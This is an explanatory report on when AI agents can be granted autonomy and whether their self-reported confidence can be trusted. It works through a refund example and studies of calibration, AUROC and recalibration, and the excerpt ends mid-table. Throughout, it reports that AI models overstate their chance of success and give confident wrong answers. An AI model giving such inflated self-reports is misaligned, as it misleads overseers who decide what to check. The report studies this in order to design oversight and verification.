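# Evidence for Granting AI Systems Autonomy, and Whether Their Own Claims of Reliability Can Count

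## What does it mean to let an AI system act on its own, and to take its word?

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that can act as well as produce text. It can run code, search a database, send an email or pay out money because its developers have connected the model to "tools", which are software functions it can call. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions sampled in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a usage study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Customer service, sales and finance made up a few percentage points each. Whoever deploys an agent has to decide which actions it may take without first asking a person. The agent itself can easily supply some evidence for that decision, such as a statement that it is 95% sure of an answer or that it has handled hundreds of similar requests correctly.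 But it can make such a statement whether or not it is true, just as a loan applicant can misstate their income.

The word "agent" has no settled definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two developers' definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic defines them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and its use of tools. Both definitions include some independence, which makes it awkward to ask whether an agent should have it. Anthropic's usage study defines an agent more simply, as an AI system equipped with tools that let it take actions, which leaves open whether it should be allowed to act independently.

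Suppose an online retailer runs a customer-service agent, and an employee must approve every refund. The agent now asks to issue refunds without approval. A wrong refund is one that the retailer's policy does not allow. Each wrong refund costs the retailer $60 if it is small and $300 if it is large, and each human review costs $3. A thousand reviews cost as much as fifty wrong small refunds or ten wrong large ones. These figures are made up, and they don't count customers whose valid claims the agent turns down.

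Researchers test customer service agents on *τ-bench* (2024), which simulates a shop and an airline where the agent can look up orders and transfer a customer to a human. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) includes the shop's rules, which require the agent to get an explicit yes from the user before it processes a return or an exchange. Because the user is the customer, this confirmation guards against misunderstandings but doesn't stop a refund that the shop should refuse.

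### What an agent can do and what it may do

Autonomy is permission for an AI system to act without a person approving each action. A grant of autonomy is a decision to give a named system this permission for a named class of actions, within stated limits. Both terms concern what a system is allowed to do, so even a highly skilled system can have very little autonomy.

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that an employee may be fully able to do a task and still need approval for it. They work at ExxonMobil, and their scheme rates an agent once for capability and once for allowed autonomy. The capability rating sets only the most autonomy the agent can be given. One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It could technically do the whole job alone, but a bad repair can corrupt other data downstream,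 so a person approves the consequential steps. Another system supports engineers who review about 20,000 oilfield reports a year. It only advises, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well. In both cases the company set permission one level below capability because of the damage a mistake could cause and the chance of reversing it.

Permission to act without approval is also different from access to tools. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "action space" for the tools and systems an agent can access, and "autonomy" for how far it acts without pausing for approval. The retailer widens the action space when it connects its agent to the payment function, and grants autonomy when it stops requiring an employee's approval before the agent calls that function.

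The same product can run under very different permissions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can turn this requirement off. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by the 750th session. The longest uninterrupted runs also lengthened smoothly across model releases, without the jumps one would expect if capability alone determined their length. Anthropic concludes that autonomy is a property of a deployment, shaped by the model, the user and the product, rather than a fixed property of the model. These figures are from late 2025 and early 2026 and describe Anthropic's own product, and some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a default setting that never suited them.

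### Five roles for the user

There are several arrangements between approving every action and approving none. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort them by the user's role. They treat the level of autonomy as a developer's choice, so they keep the model, tools and task (explaining the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) the same and vary only the user's role. The last column of the table below applies their scheme to refunds.

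| Level and role | Division of work | An action in the research task | An action in the refund case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request | Suggests search queries when the user opens a browser | Looks up a delivery date for the employee, who decides and pays |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and work; the user can take over at any point | Summarises reports while the user analyses data | Drafts the refund while the employee inspects a photo of the damage |
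| 3. Consultant | The agent does most of the work and seeks advice | Asks which areas of the literature to explore further | Asks how much leeway to give a long-standing customer |
| 4. Approver | The user steps in only for obstacles and consequential actions | Requests a password for a closed database | Pays small refunds and requests a yes before a large one |
| 5. Observer | The user can read the logs and switch the agent off | Delivers a finished report with no contact on the way | Pays every refund |

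The retailer's question falls mostly at the approver level, where Feng and colleagues see two difficulties. Inattentive users may approve requests without reading them, and an agent told to ask before consequential actions may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential. Their definition of a user also includes other AI systems, so an agent that answers to a second agent could still count as having an approver, but it acts autonomously if no person approves its actions.

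### Four kinds of claim

A self-report is any statement an AI system produces about its own reliability, confidence, conduct or completed work. Some self-reports are much easier to check than others.

The refund agent might say that it is 95% sure this customer is entitled to a refund. One wrong refund can't refute that, because a 95% chance of being right leaves a 5% chance of being wrong. Somebody would have to compare many such statements with what happened to see whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The agent might also claim to be reliable at a class of tasks, for instance to handle damaged-parcel refunds correctly 98% of the time. Somebody can test this by counting the correct refunds, provided that the checked cases resemble the ones to come. Or the agent might report that it checked the delivery date and that the payment went through. The activity log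 and the payment record may be enough to verify this.

A system can express confidence in a single action in several ways. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the probabilities that a language model assigns to the text it produces, the confidence it states in words, and behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. An employee who reviews refunds sees only the text, so stated confidence matters most in practice, meaning the probability of success that a system gives in words or numbers.

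Developers also make claims, for example that a product resolves 98% of refund requests correctly. These are not self-reports, which are a system's own statements about one action, a class of tasks or finished work. But they are relevant here when a buyer accepts them as evidence in place of self-reports, and they need checking just as much. Feng and colleagues ask how anyone could verify a developer's assertion that its agent operates at a given level of autonomy, and propose "autonomy certificates" that an outside body would issue after its own tests. Any of these claims would need the support of a track record, meaning a set of past actions whose outcomes somebody checked without relying on the system's own statement.

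### Acting alone on a class of tasks, and letting one refund through

Eligibility is whether a system may act alone on a class of tasks. The retailer decides this in advance, perhaps separately for small and large refunds, and may need to revisit it when the agent or the policy changes. Routing is whether a particular action should go to a person, a question that arises with every refund. Singapore's governance framework for agents treats these as separate duties. According to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from the country's digital ministry, organisations should select suitable uses and limit an agent's powers beforehand, and also define checkpoints at which a person must give approval.

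People often confuse eligibility with routing, and evidence that suits one can be useless for the other. Eligibility depends on how often the agent errs across a class of tasks and how much harm its errors do on average. An agent that gets 98% of small refunds right may deserve to handle them alone, but that rate doesn't show which of the next hundred it will get wrong. Routing needs a signal that differs from one refund to the next. Conversely, a statement of 99% confidence in one refund is at most a reason to let that refund through, and a long run of such statements is not a track record unless someone has checked the outcomes.

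Routing can follow a rule that doesn't rely on the agent's word, such as sending every large refund to an employee. Other arrangements let the agent decide when to stop, so the routing depends on a self-report. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests some awareness of its own uncertainty. The company adds that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

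### Calibration and ranking ability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides reliability into four dimensions: consistency, robustness, safety and recognising likely failure. It warns that improving capability does not automatically improve reliability. For stated confidence, recognising likely failure has two components, calibration and ranking ability. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the system succeeds, so about 80% of the cases given 80% confidence succeed. Ranking ability is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Its usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

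A system can have either property without the other. For example, two agents could process the same ten refunds, both get eight right and two wrong, and differ only in the confidence they state.

| | Confidence in the eight right refunds | Confidence in the two wrong refunds | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| Agent B | 99% | 95% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 1 |

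Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the two mistakes. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that this is true of any constant forecast equal to the success rate. Agent B gives every correct refund a higher confidence than any wrong one, but all the refunds it rates at 95% are wrong. If an employee reviews every refund that agent B rates below 97%, two reviews at $3 each stop both errors. With agent A, any cut-off sends the employee either all ten refunds, for $30, or none, in which case two wrong small refunds cost $120. But choosing the 97% cut-off requires knowing how earlier cases turned out. A retailer that took agent B's figures at face value would expect about two errors per hundred refunds, when the actual rate is twenty per hundred.

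The table includes two other measures. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and the observed success rate, calculated within bands of similar confidence and weighted by the number of cases in each. The Brier score is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better.

ECE depends on where the analyst draws the bands. With 95% and 99% in separate bands, agent B scores 0.198; with a single band from 90% to 100%, it scores 0.182. Lin and colleagues note that such choices can change which of several methods scores best. The Brier score gives the two agents almost the same score, although their faults are opposite. Murphy's 1973 decomposition explains why. The score equals a base-rate term, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating good cases from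 bad. With eight successes in ten, the base-rate term is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for both agents. For agent A, the penalty and the credit are both zero. For agent B, the credit is 0.16 and the penalty for its inflated numbers is 0.18.

AUROC depends only on the order of the numbers, not their scale. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses it because the confidence that models state is often mis-scaled. Actual systems tend to fall between agent A and agent B. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) collects AUROC values from earlier work and finds most of them between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In its simulation, with an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the valid answers. Refunds are a different task, but a retailer whose agent ranked its cases no better could end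 up paying to review many sound refunds.

A refund also takes several steps. The agent identifies the customer, finds the order, applies the policy and pays, and its confidence can be well calibrated for each step but not for the whole refund. Lin and colleagues prove this with a coin example. Suppose a task succeeds only if two steps both succeed, and each step succeeds exactly when the coin lands heads. A confidence of 50% in each step is perfectly calibrated, and the product is 25%, but the task succeeds half the time. If one step instead succeeds on heads and the other on tails, 50% is still calibrated for each step and the product is still 25%, but the task never succeeds. The figures for single steps don't show whether the errors occur together. The retailer therefore needs the agent's confidence that the refund as a whole is right, and has to check that figure against how whole refunds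 turn out.

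## How well do AI systems predict their own success?

Early results were encouraging. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues asked language models whether their own answers were true and recorded the probability each model assigned to the word "True". According to *Not One Belief* (2026), these probabilities were fairly well calibrated for large models on many tasks that take a single reply. Kadavath and colleagues also measured P(IK), the "probability that I know", and found that models could often predict which questions they would answer correctly.

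Most agent tasks, though, are much larger than answering a question. An agent that repairs a program has to find the fault, change the code and avoid breaking anything else, and it starts with little idea of what it will run into. The probability of the word "True" is also a quantity inside the model, not a stated confidence. The 2022 findings therefore do not show whether stated confidence predicts the outcome of a long task that involves actions.

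### Forecasts about software repairs

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested whether models can predict their success at a task, rather than whether they know an answer. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems that require an average of 107 lines of changes across about four files. A separate instance of the same model, which could read the project's files but not run the tests, estimated the chance of success. Before the work, it saw the task and the existing code. During the work, it saw the record so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch (the proposed code change). In a variant of this last stage, it was prompted to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

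| Model and actual success rate | Time of estimate | Average estimate | ECE | AUROC (95% interval where reported) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before the work | 70% | 0.35 | 0.62 (0.50 to 0.75) |
| | After the work | 73% | 0.42 | 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70) |
| | After a search for bugs | 61% | 0.30 | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before the work | 99% | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | After the work | 77% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
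| | After a search for bugs | 62% | 0.53 | 0.57 (0.43 to 0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before the work | 64% | 0.38 | 0.64 (0.49 to 0.78) |
| | After the work | 61% | 0.37 | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67) |
| | After a search for bugs | 47% | 0.24 | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.76) |

All three models succeeded far less often than they predicted, and most of their errors were overestimates. For failed tasks, 62% of the estimates were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

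The AUROC values are hard to interpret because the sample is small, with only 22 successes for Gemini. Of the seven intervals in the table, only the one for Claude's estimates after a search for bugs lies entirely above 0.5. Most of the estimates may be no better than chance at ranking the patches, although some may be moderately good.

By Brier score, where lower is better, all three models predicted their own success less accurately than someone who knew only their overall success rates would have. Giving every GPT-5.2-Codex patch a 35% chance, the model's measured success rate, without looking at the patch would score 0.35 × 0.65, or about 0.23. The model's own estimates after the work scored 0.40. The same comparison gives 0.17 against 0.65 for Gemini and 0.20 against 0.36 for Claude. The models did not have these measured rates when they made their estimates.

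For all three models, estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than those made after seeing the finished patch, though none of the differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the estimator from how hard the task was. On one task for the web browser qutebrowser, the initial estimate was 45% because the exact name of a setting was uncertain. The estimate rose to 82% once the estimator had a tidy patch to review, but the patch failed.

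As the models worked, their confidence tended to fall whether or not the attempt was going well. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% at the first checkpoint to 17% at the last, which is below its success rate. Its confidence fell slightly more on attempts that succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points). Gemini was a partial exception. Its estimates became better at separating successes from failures, with AUROC rising from 0.49, about chance, to 0.64 by the halfway point.

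Telling reviewers to look for bugs lowered their estimates by 12 to 15 percentage points, sometimes for good reason. In one case, a reviewer without that instruction estimated an 85% chance of success for a one-line patch that added a field to a list. The reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave the field out and estimated 25%, and the patch did fail. The instruction also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

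Lower estimates aren't necessarily more informative, however. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the prompt lowered estimates by 12 points on failures and 11 on successes, so it barely helped to separate the two. Kaddour and colleagues also applied Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from stated confidence to observed success, to this model's ordinary estimates. This reduced the ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. But a rising curve changes the estimates without changing their order, so the AUROC stayed at 0.58. An estimate of 35% for every patch would also have an ECE near zero, like agent A's constant 80% in the refund example, even though it couldn't distinguish successes from failures.

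Conversely, taking the higher of the estimates made before and after the work gave GPT-5.2-Codex its best AUROC, 0.68, but its worst overconfidence, 44 points. For Gemini and Claude, the bug search lowered estimates more on failures than on successes. That would improve the ranking, but again the differences aren't significant.

Consulting other models did not easily fix overconfidence. In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, while Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own, and ratings were overconfident in every pairing. Before attempting the tasks, all three models made the same prediction about success in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

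### Forecasts with money at stake

The estimators in that experiment had nothing at stake and no record of how earlier forecasts had turned out. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) added both stakes and feedback in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, but started with a simpler test, in which Llama, GPT and Claude models forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks and then attempted them. Every model was overconfident, but most ranked the tasks by likely success better than chance. More capable models were not generally better at forecasting. The Claude family was the only one in which overconfidence shrank and ranking tended to improve as capability rose. The models had to answer without hidden reasoning, because otherwise they could have solved the task before forecasting.

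Next, each model played a contractor who was offered nine coding contracts in turn and could decline any of them. Each accepted contract paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for incorrect code. The model could see its earlier decisions and their outcomes, and was instructed to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. Barkan and colleagues built most of the sequences from 271 tasks that all the tested models had solved and 193 that all had failed, so that half the contracts were solvable. A model that accepted every contract, or none, would earn zero on average, while one that accepted only the contracts it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

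By the ninth contract, every model still estimated its average chance of success at above 50%. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its estimates only somewhat, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half the offers, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more over time. Their AUROC values barely changed, so most of the gain came from declining more offers, which let the models benefit from the modest ranking ability they already had.

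The models' decisions were sensible given their estimates. If the chance of success is p, a contract earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars on average, so an agent that cares only about average profit should accept whenever p is above 50%. An agent that dislikes losses will want a higher chance. For each model, Barkan and colleagues looked for a minimum chance of success above which it accepted contracts, separately for each level of accumulated profit, and found that this cut-off accounted for nearly all of the model's choices.

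The researchers used the cut-offs to calculate how risk-averse each model was. Suppose a model with no profit yet is indifferent between accepting and declining a contract that it thinks has a 70% chance of gaining a dollar and a 30% chance of losing one. That model weighs the loss of a dollar 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as heavily as the gain of one. All the models were risk-averse, which should have protected them from losses, but overconfidence can undo that protection. If a model gives a contract an 80% chance of success, it expects to gain 60 cents on average, but it will gain nothing on average if such contracts succeed only half the time.

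This matters for self-reports because it shows that a model's stated confidence predicts what the model will do. It also means that an agent told to consult an employee when its confidence is below a certain level could follow that instruction faithfully and still ask too rarely.

In the last experiment, five OpenAI and five Claude models attempted 499 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls for each. This time the model doing the task estimated its own chance of success after every call and again after submitting its work. All the Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. For four of the ten models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off), the final estimates ranked the tasks significantly better than the first ones. The Sonnet models' ranking improved early, when their confidence rose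 quickly on the problems they would solve, then got worse as their confidence slowly rose on the others too. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the rest.

### Forecasts about research questions

Confidence looks much more useful in a study of agents that search the web. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download: Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6. The 646 questions came from BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online, from its Chinese counterpart, and from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Each model attempted each question eight times and stated its confidence at every step.

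At the final step, the AUROC averaged 0.85 over the 15 combinations of model and question set, ranging from 0.74 to 0.92. Halfway through, none of the signals tested averaged more than 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Stated confidence did better than measures based on the probabilities of the words in the output, and combining the two brought no improvement.

Li and colleagues suggest that an agent's early confidence is a poor guide to its success because the agent keeps changing direction. One question asked for a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent's confidence fell from 70% to 55% as it tried different combinations of clues, in lines of search that it later dropped. Its confidence rose to 85% when it found Francis L. Bartels, the correct answer, and to 95% after it checked him against the question. About 87%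 of BrowseComp attempts contained at least one change of direction, and the average was 8.5. Final confidence was 15 points higher than in the first 70% of the attempt when the answer was right, and 6 points lower when it was wrong.

The wording of the prompt could explain part of the weakness halfway through. In the main experiment, it asked how likely the next step was to produce useful information, not how likely the final answer was to be right. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues for using the eventual outcome as the target, because a long task has many valid routes and several different steps may be correct at any point. But when Li and colleagues tried two prompts about the final answer, with one model and two of the question sets, ranking was still weak early and improved sharply at the end.

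Even at the end, confidence was far too high. It averaged 77% halfway through and 65% at completion, while only 31% of the attempts succeeded. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.46 halfway through and 0.34 at completion, almost exactly the gap between average confidence and the success rate at each point. That can only happen if confidence was too high in practically every band.

Agent B in the refund example also combined good ranking with inflated numbers, which is possible because AUROC depends only on order. Li and colleagues tested a rule that predicts failure whenever final confidence is below 90%. The rule caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the answers it flagged were wrong. Since 62% of all attempts failed on average, these figures imply that roughly a third of the answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more were wrong, compared with the one in ten at most that a reader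 would expect from the stated confidence.

The ranking was still good enough to act on. Agents that restarted when their final confidence was low gave more accurate answers than agents that paused to reconsider partway through, using a similar number of steps.

### Why the results differ

After the work was finished, the AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58 for the software repairs and averaged 0.85 for the research questions. Both figures are for finished work, so timing can't explain the gap. Halfway through, the two studies had roughly similar results. The three coding models scored 0.51, 0.52 and 0.64, and the research agents averaged 0.60 at best.

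The subject matter alone also doesn't determine how well an agent predicts its own success. Li and colleagues ran three of their models on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks, many of them programming work, that an agent carries out by typing commands. At the end of the tasks, AUROC was 0.79 for GLM-4.7, 0.85 for the smaller Qwen model and 0.87 for the larger. Halfway through, it ranged from 0.66 to 0.78, which was better than on the research questions. The agents also changed direction less often, perhaps because commands alter files and so make it harder to switch approach.

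A more promising explanation is that the estimates came from different judges with different information. The research agents judged their own work with access to the whole search. Kaddour and colleagues used a fresh instance that was given the patch but not the steps that led to it. Li and colleagues also had another model, GLM-5.1, monitor GLM-4.7 at work on BrowseComp for signs such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, the observer ranked attempts better than the agent's own confidence did, scoring 0.68 against the agent's 0.56. At the end, the agent's confidence ranked them better, scoring 0.93 against the observer's 0.81.

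A fresh instance of a model can judge attempts reasonably well if it has the record of them. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, gave models the logs of 32 attempts at each of a set of command-line tasks and asked them to score every attempt. When GLM-5.2 reviewed its own attempts, picking the one it scored highest closed 74% of the gap between a random choice and a perfect one on one benchmark, and 52% on another. This was easier in one respect, because the model only had to compare attempts at the same task. Still, the result suggests that the reviewers of the software patches were hindered more by what they couldn't see than by being new to the work. Having done the work doesn't guarantee a good estimate either. In the experiment by Barkan and colleagues, the acting model made the estimates, and for six of the ten models, the estimates made at the end were not significantly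 better at ranking than those made at the start.

The mix of tasks might also inflate the research agents' AUROC, because a model can score well by recognising that some questions are easy and others hopeless. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* warns that a pooled score doesn't separate this from predicting whether a particular attempt will succeed. Li and colleagues grouped BrowseComp questions by how often GLM-4.7 answered them correctly. Five steps after the last change of direction, the AUROC was 0.74 within the hard group, 0.82 within the medium group and 0.77 within the easy group. Differences in difficulty therefore don't account for most of the ranking ability, at least for that model.

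No model appears in both studies, so differences between the models may explain some of the gap. Settling this would require running the same models on the same tasks and collecting estimates from both the acting agent and a newcomer. For now, the evidence favours asking late in the task and using an estimator that has the full record. With refunds, that would mean asking the agent how confident it is after it has checked the order and the policy but before it pays.

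### Models released since mid-2026

Nearly all of these results describe models from before mid-2026, and there are signs of progress since the oldest of them. On the calibration test *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.191 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.149 for Opus 4.5 and 0.103 for Opus 4.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.213 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.103. Opus 4.6 got 76% of its answers right, so a constant forecast of 76% would have scored 0.18. Its stated confidence was therefore informative, unlike the estimates for the software patches. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, much worse than the 0.25 it would have scored with a constant forecast. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* also finds better calibration in recent models, but no consistent improvement in ranking ability.

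GLM-5.2, the strongest model that Suvarna and colleagues tested, was less overconfident about long tasks than the models in the earlier studies. Before starting work, it overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of command-line tasks and by 15 on a harder set. Two small models that can run on a personal device overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Even so, GLM-5.2's Brier score on the easier set was 0.21, slightly worse than the 0.20 it would have scored by always predicting 73%, its actual success rate. Suvarna and colleagues report no AUROC.

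*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) covers the newest models with published figures. Sánchez asked six models 41 invented finance and insurance questions, three times each, and gave them a folder of documents to search. The folder held either only the documents with the answer or those documents plus many irrelevant ones. Two of the models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. The table covers the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence.

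| Model | Folder | Answers rated 90% or higher | Average confidence in them | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Relevant documents only | 123 of 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full folder | 118 of 123 | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| Fable 5 | Relevant documents only | 97 of 123 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Fable 5 | Full folder | 81 of 118 | 93.5% | 88.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a similar, very high confidence rating. Fable 5's top ratings were close to accurate, and it gave low ratings more often. With the full folder, it rated six answers below 60%, and five of those were wrong. Sánchez doesn't report AUROC values, but they can be roughly calculated from his counts. If answers in the same confidence band count as ties, the AUROC with the full folder is about 0.70 for Fable 5 and 0.57 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

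These figures need some caution because the set of questions is small and the study has a single author, who works for a company. Its automatic grader also marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million", so the models looked more overconfident than they were. Across all six models, 72% of the wrong answers in the full-folder condition had a stated confidence of 80% or more. With provisional corrections to the grading, that share fell to about 50%. The other four models were GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8-Max, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse Spark 1.2.

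None of these studies covers GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI introduced in September 2026. OpenAI cautions in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures in its own alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings. Results for earlier models are a poor substitute for tests of Astra itself, because Barkan and colleagues found no general tendency for more capable models to predict their success better, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 state their confidence very differently on the same questions.

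## How can stated confidence be corrected and used to decide what a person checks?

Overstated confidence can still be useful to someone who knows how much to lower it. Suppose the retailer's agent rated 400 refunds at 95%, and employees later found that 320 of them, or 80%, were right. The retailer should then treat the next refund rated at 95% as having an 80% chance of being right. Replacing a stated confidence with the success rate of past cases given the same confidence is called recalibration. The retailer would do this separately for each confidence level. It can do so using only past ratings and checked outcomes, without access to the model or an explanation of why the agent is overconfident.

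### When the correction stops working

If 320 of 400 cases succeed, the 95% interval for the long-run success rate is about 76% to 84%. If 8 of 10 succeed, the observed rate is also 80%, but the interval is about 44% to 97%, too wide to be of much use. Merging neighbouring bands of stated confidence puts more cases in each, but it means treating a refund rated at 80% like one rated at 95%.

Harder cases are a more serious problem because there is no sign of them in the old record. If most of the 400 refunds were for lost parcels, which a tracking number can settle, the 80% is a poor guide to disputes over damaged goods. Alves and Vermeersch (2026) measured an effect of this kind in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*. They had a small model with 2 billion parameters answer questions, nearly all of them about a passage of text, and trained a scorer to estimate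 whether each answer was right. Among answers that scored above 0.5, 95% were right on new questions from the collections used to train the scorer, but only 88% were right on questions from six other collections.

Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight models decisions such as loan approvals and content moderation, and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it referred a decision to a human. GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%. But its estimate was 38 points too low for one group of loan applications and 27 points too high for one group of online comments. A correction based on the average would leave both errors in place. The retailer could keep a separate record for each kind of refund, but each band would then have fewer cases.

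A new model version can make the record useless. In the same experiment, Llama 3.3 70B underestimated its accuracy in most groups of cases, while Llama 4 Maverick, from the next generation, overestimated its accuracy in at least three-quarters of them. After an upgrade, a retailer that routinely raised the older model's confidence figures would be raising figures that were already too high.

If employees check only the refunds with low confidence, the record will also stop including outcomes for the ones rated at 95%, so the retailer has to audit a random sample of unreviewed refunds.

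Even a perfect correction doesn't show which refunds are wrong. All 400 refunds in the example now have a corrected confidence of 80%, including the 80 wrong ones. A correction that rises with stated confidence leaves the AUROC unchanged, as with the software patches that Kaddour and colleagues studied. A band-by-band correction could help slightly if refunds rated at 90% turned out right more often than those rated at 95%. It would put the two groups in the right order, but it couldn't sort the refunds within either group.

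Alves and Vermeersch rescaled eight confidence measures, after which each had an ECE of 0.02 or less. For their own scorer, the ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.006 and the AUROC stayed at 0.88. The Brier scores still ranged from 0.09 for that scorer to 0.15 for the model's stated confidence, while a constant forecast would have scored 0.16. Since calibration was almost equal across the measures, the remaining differences came from ranking ability.

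### A score that rewards accurate confidence

A developer could instead train the model to state better figures in the first place. This requires a score that the model can't improve by exaggerating, which statisticians call a proper scoring rule. The Brier score is one. Let *p* be the true chance that a refund is right and *c* the confidence that the agent states. The refund is right with probability *p*, and the loss is then (1 − *c*)². It is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and the loss is then *c*². The expected loss is therefore

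*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

If the true chance is 80% and the agent states 95%, the expected loss is 0.15² + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.0225 + 0.16 = 0.1825. Stating 80% removes the first term and leaves 0.16, which comes from uncertainty about the refund itself and does not depend on *c*.

Simpler scores can fail this test. If the loss were just the distance between the stated confidence and the outcome, the same agent's expected loss would be 0.32 if it stated 80%, 0.23 if it stated 95% and 0.20 if it stated 100%, so it would do best by claiming certainty. Even a proper rule rewards the agent only for stating the confidence its information supports, and only when the score is used in its training. An agent already in use loses nothing by overstating its confidence unless somebody acts on the score.

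The Brier score also has a loophole when the model chooses the answer as well as the confidence. The model could give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state 0% confidence and have no loss. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) closes the loophole by awarding one point for a right answer and subtracting the Brier loss. A model that states its true chance of success, *p*, then scores *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.64 on average, compared with 0 for a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence.

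Some proper scoring rules don't work here. The logarithmic score, for example, has no upper limit on the loss. Under it, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, so the model would do better to answer wrongly on purpose and state 0% confidence, which earns 0.

### What training achieves

Damani and colleagues tried their reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. They used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs hidden among irrelevant ones. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model would often lack the evidence it needed. The last two columns of the table give averages over six other question sets in subjects such as mathematics, science and general knowledge.

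| Training | Right answers, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
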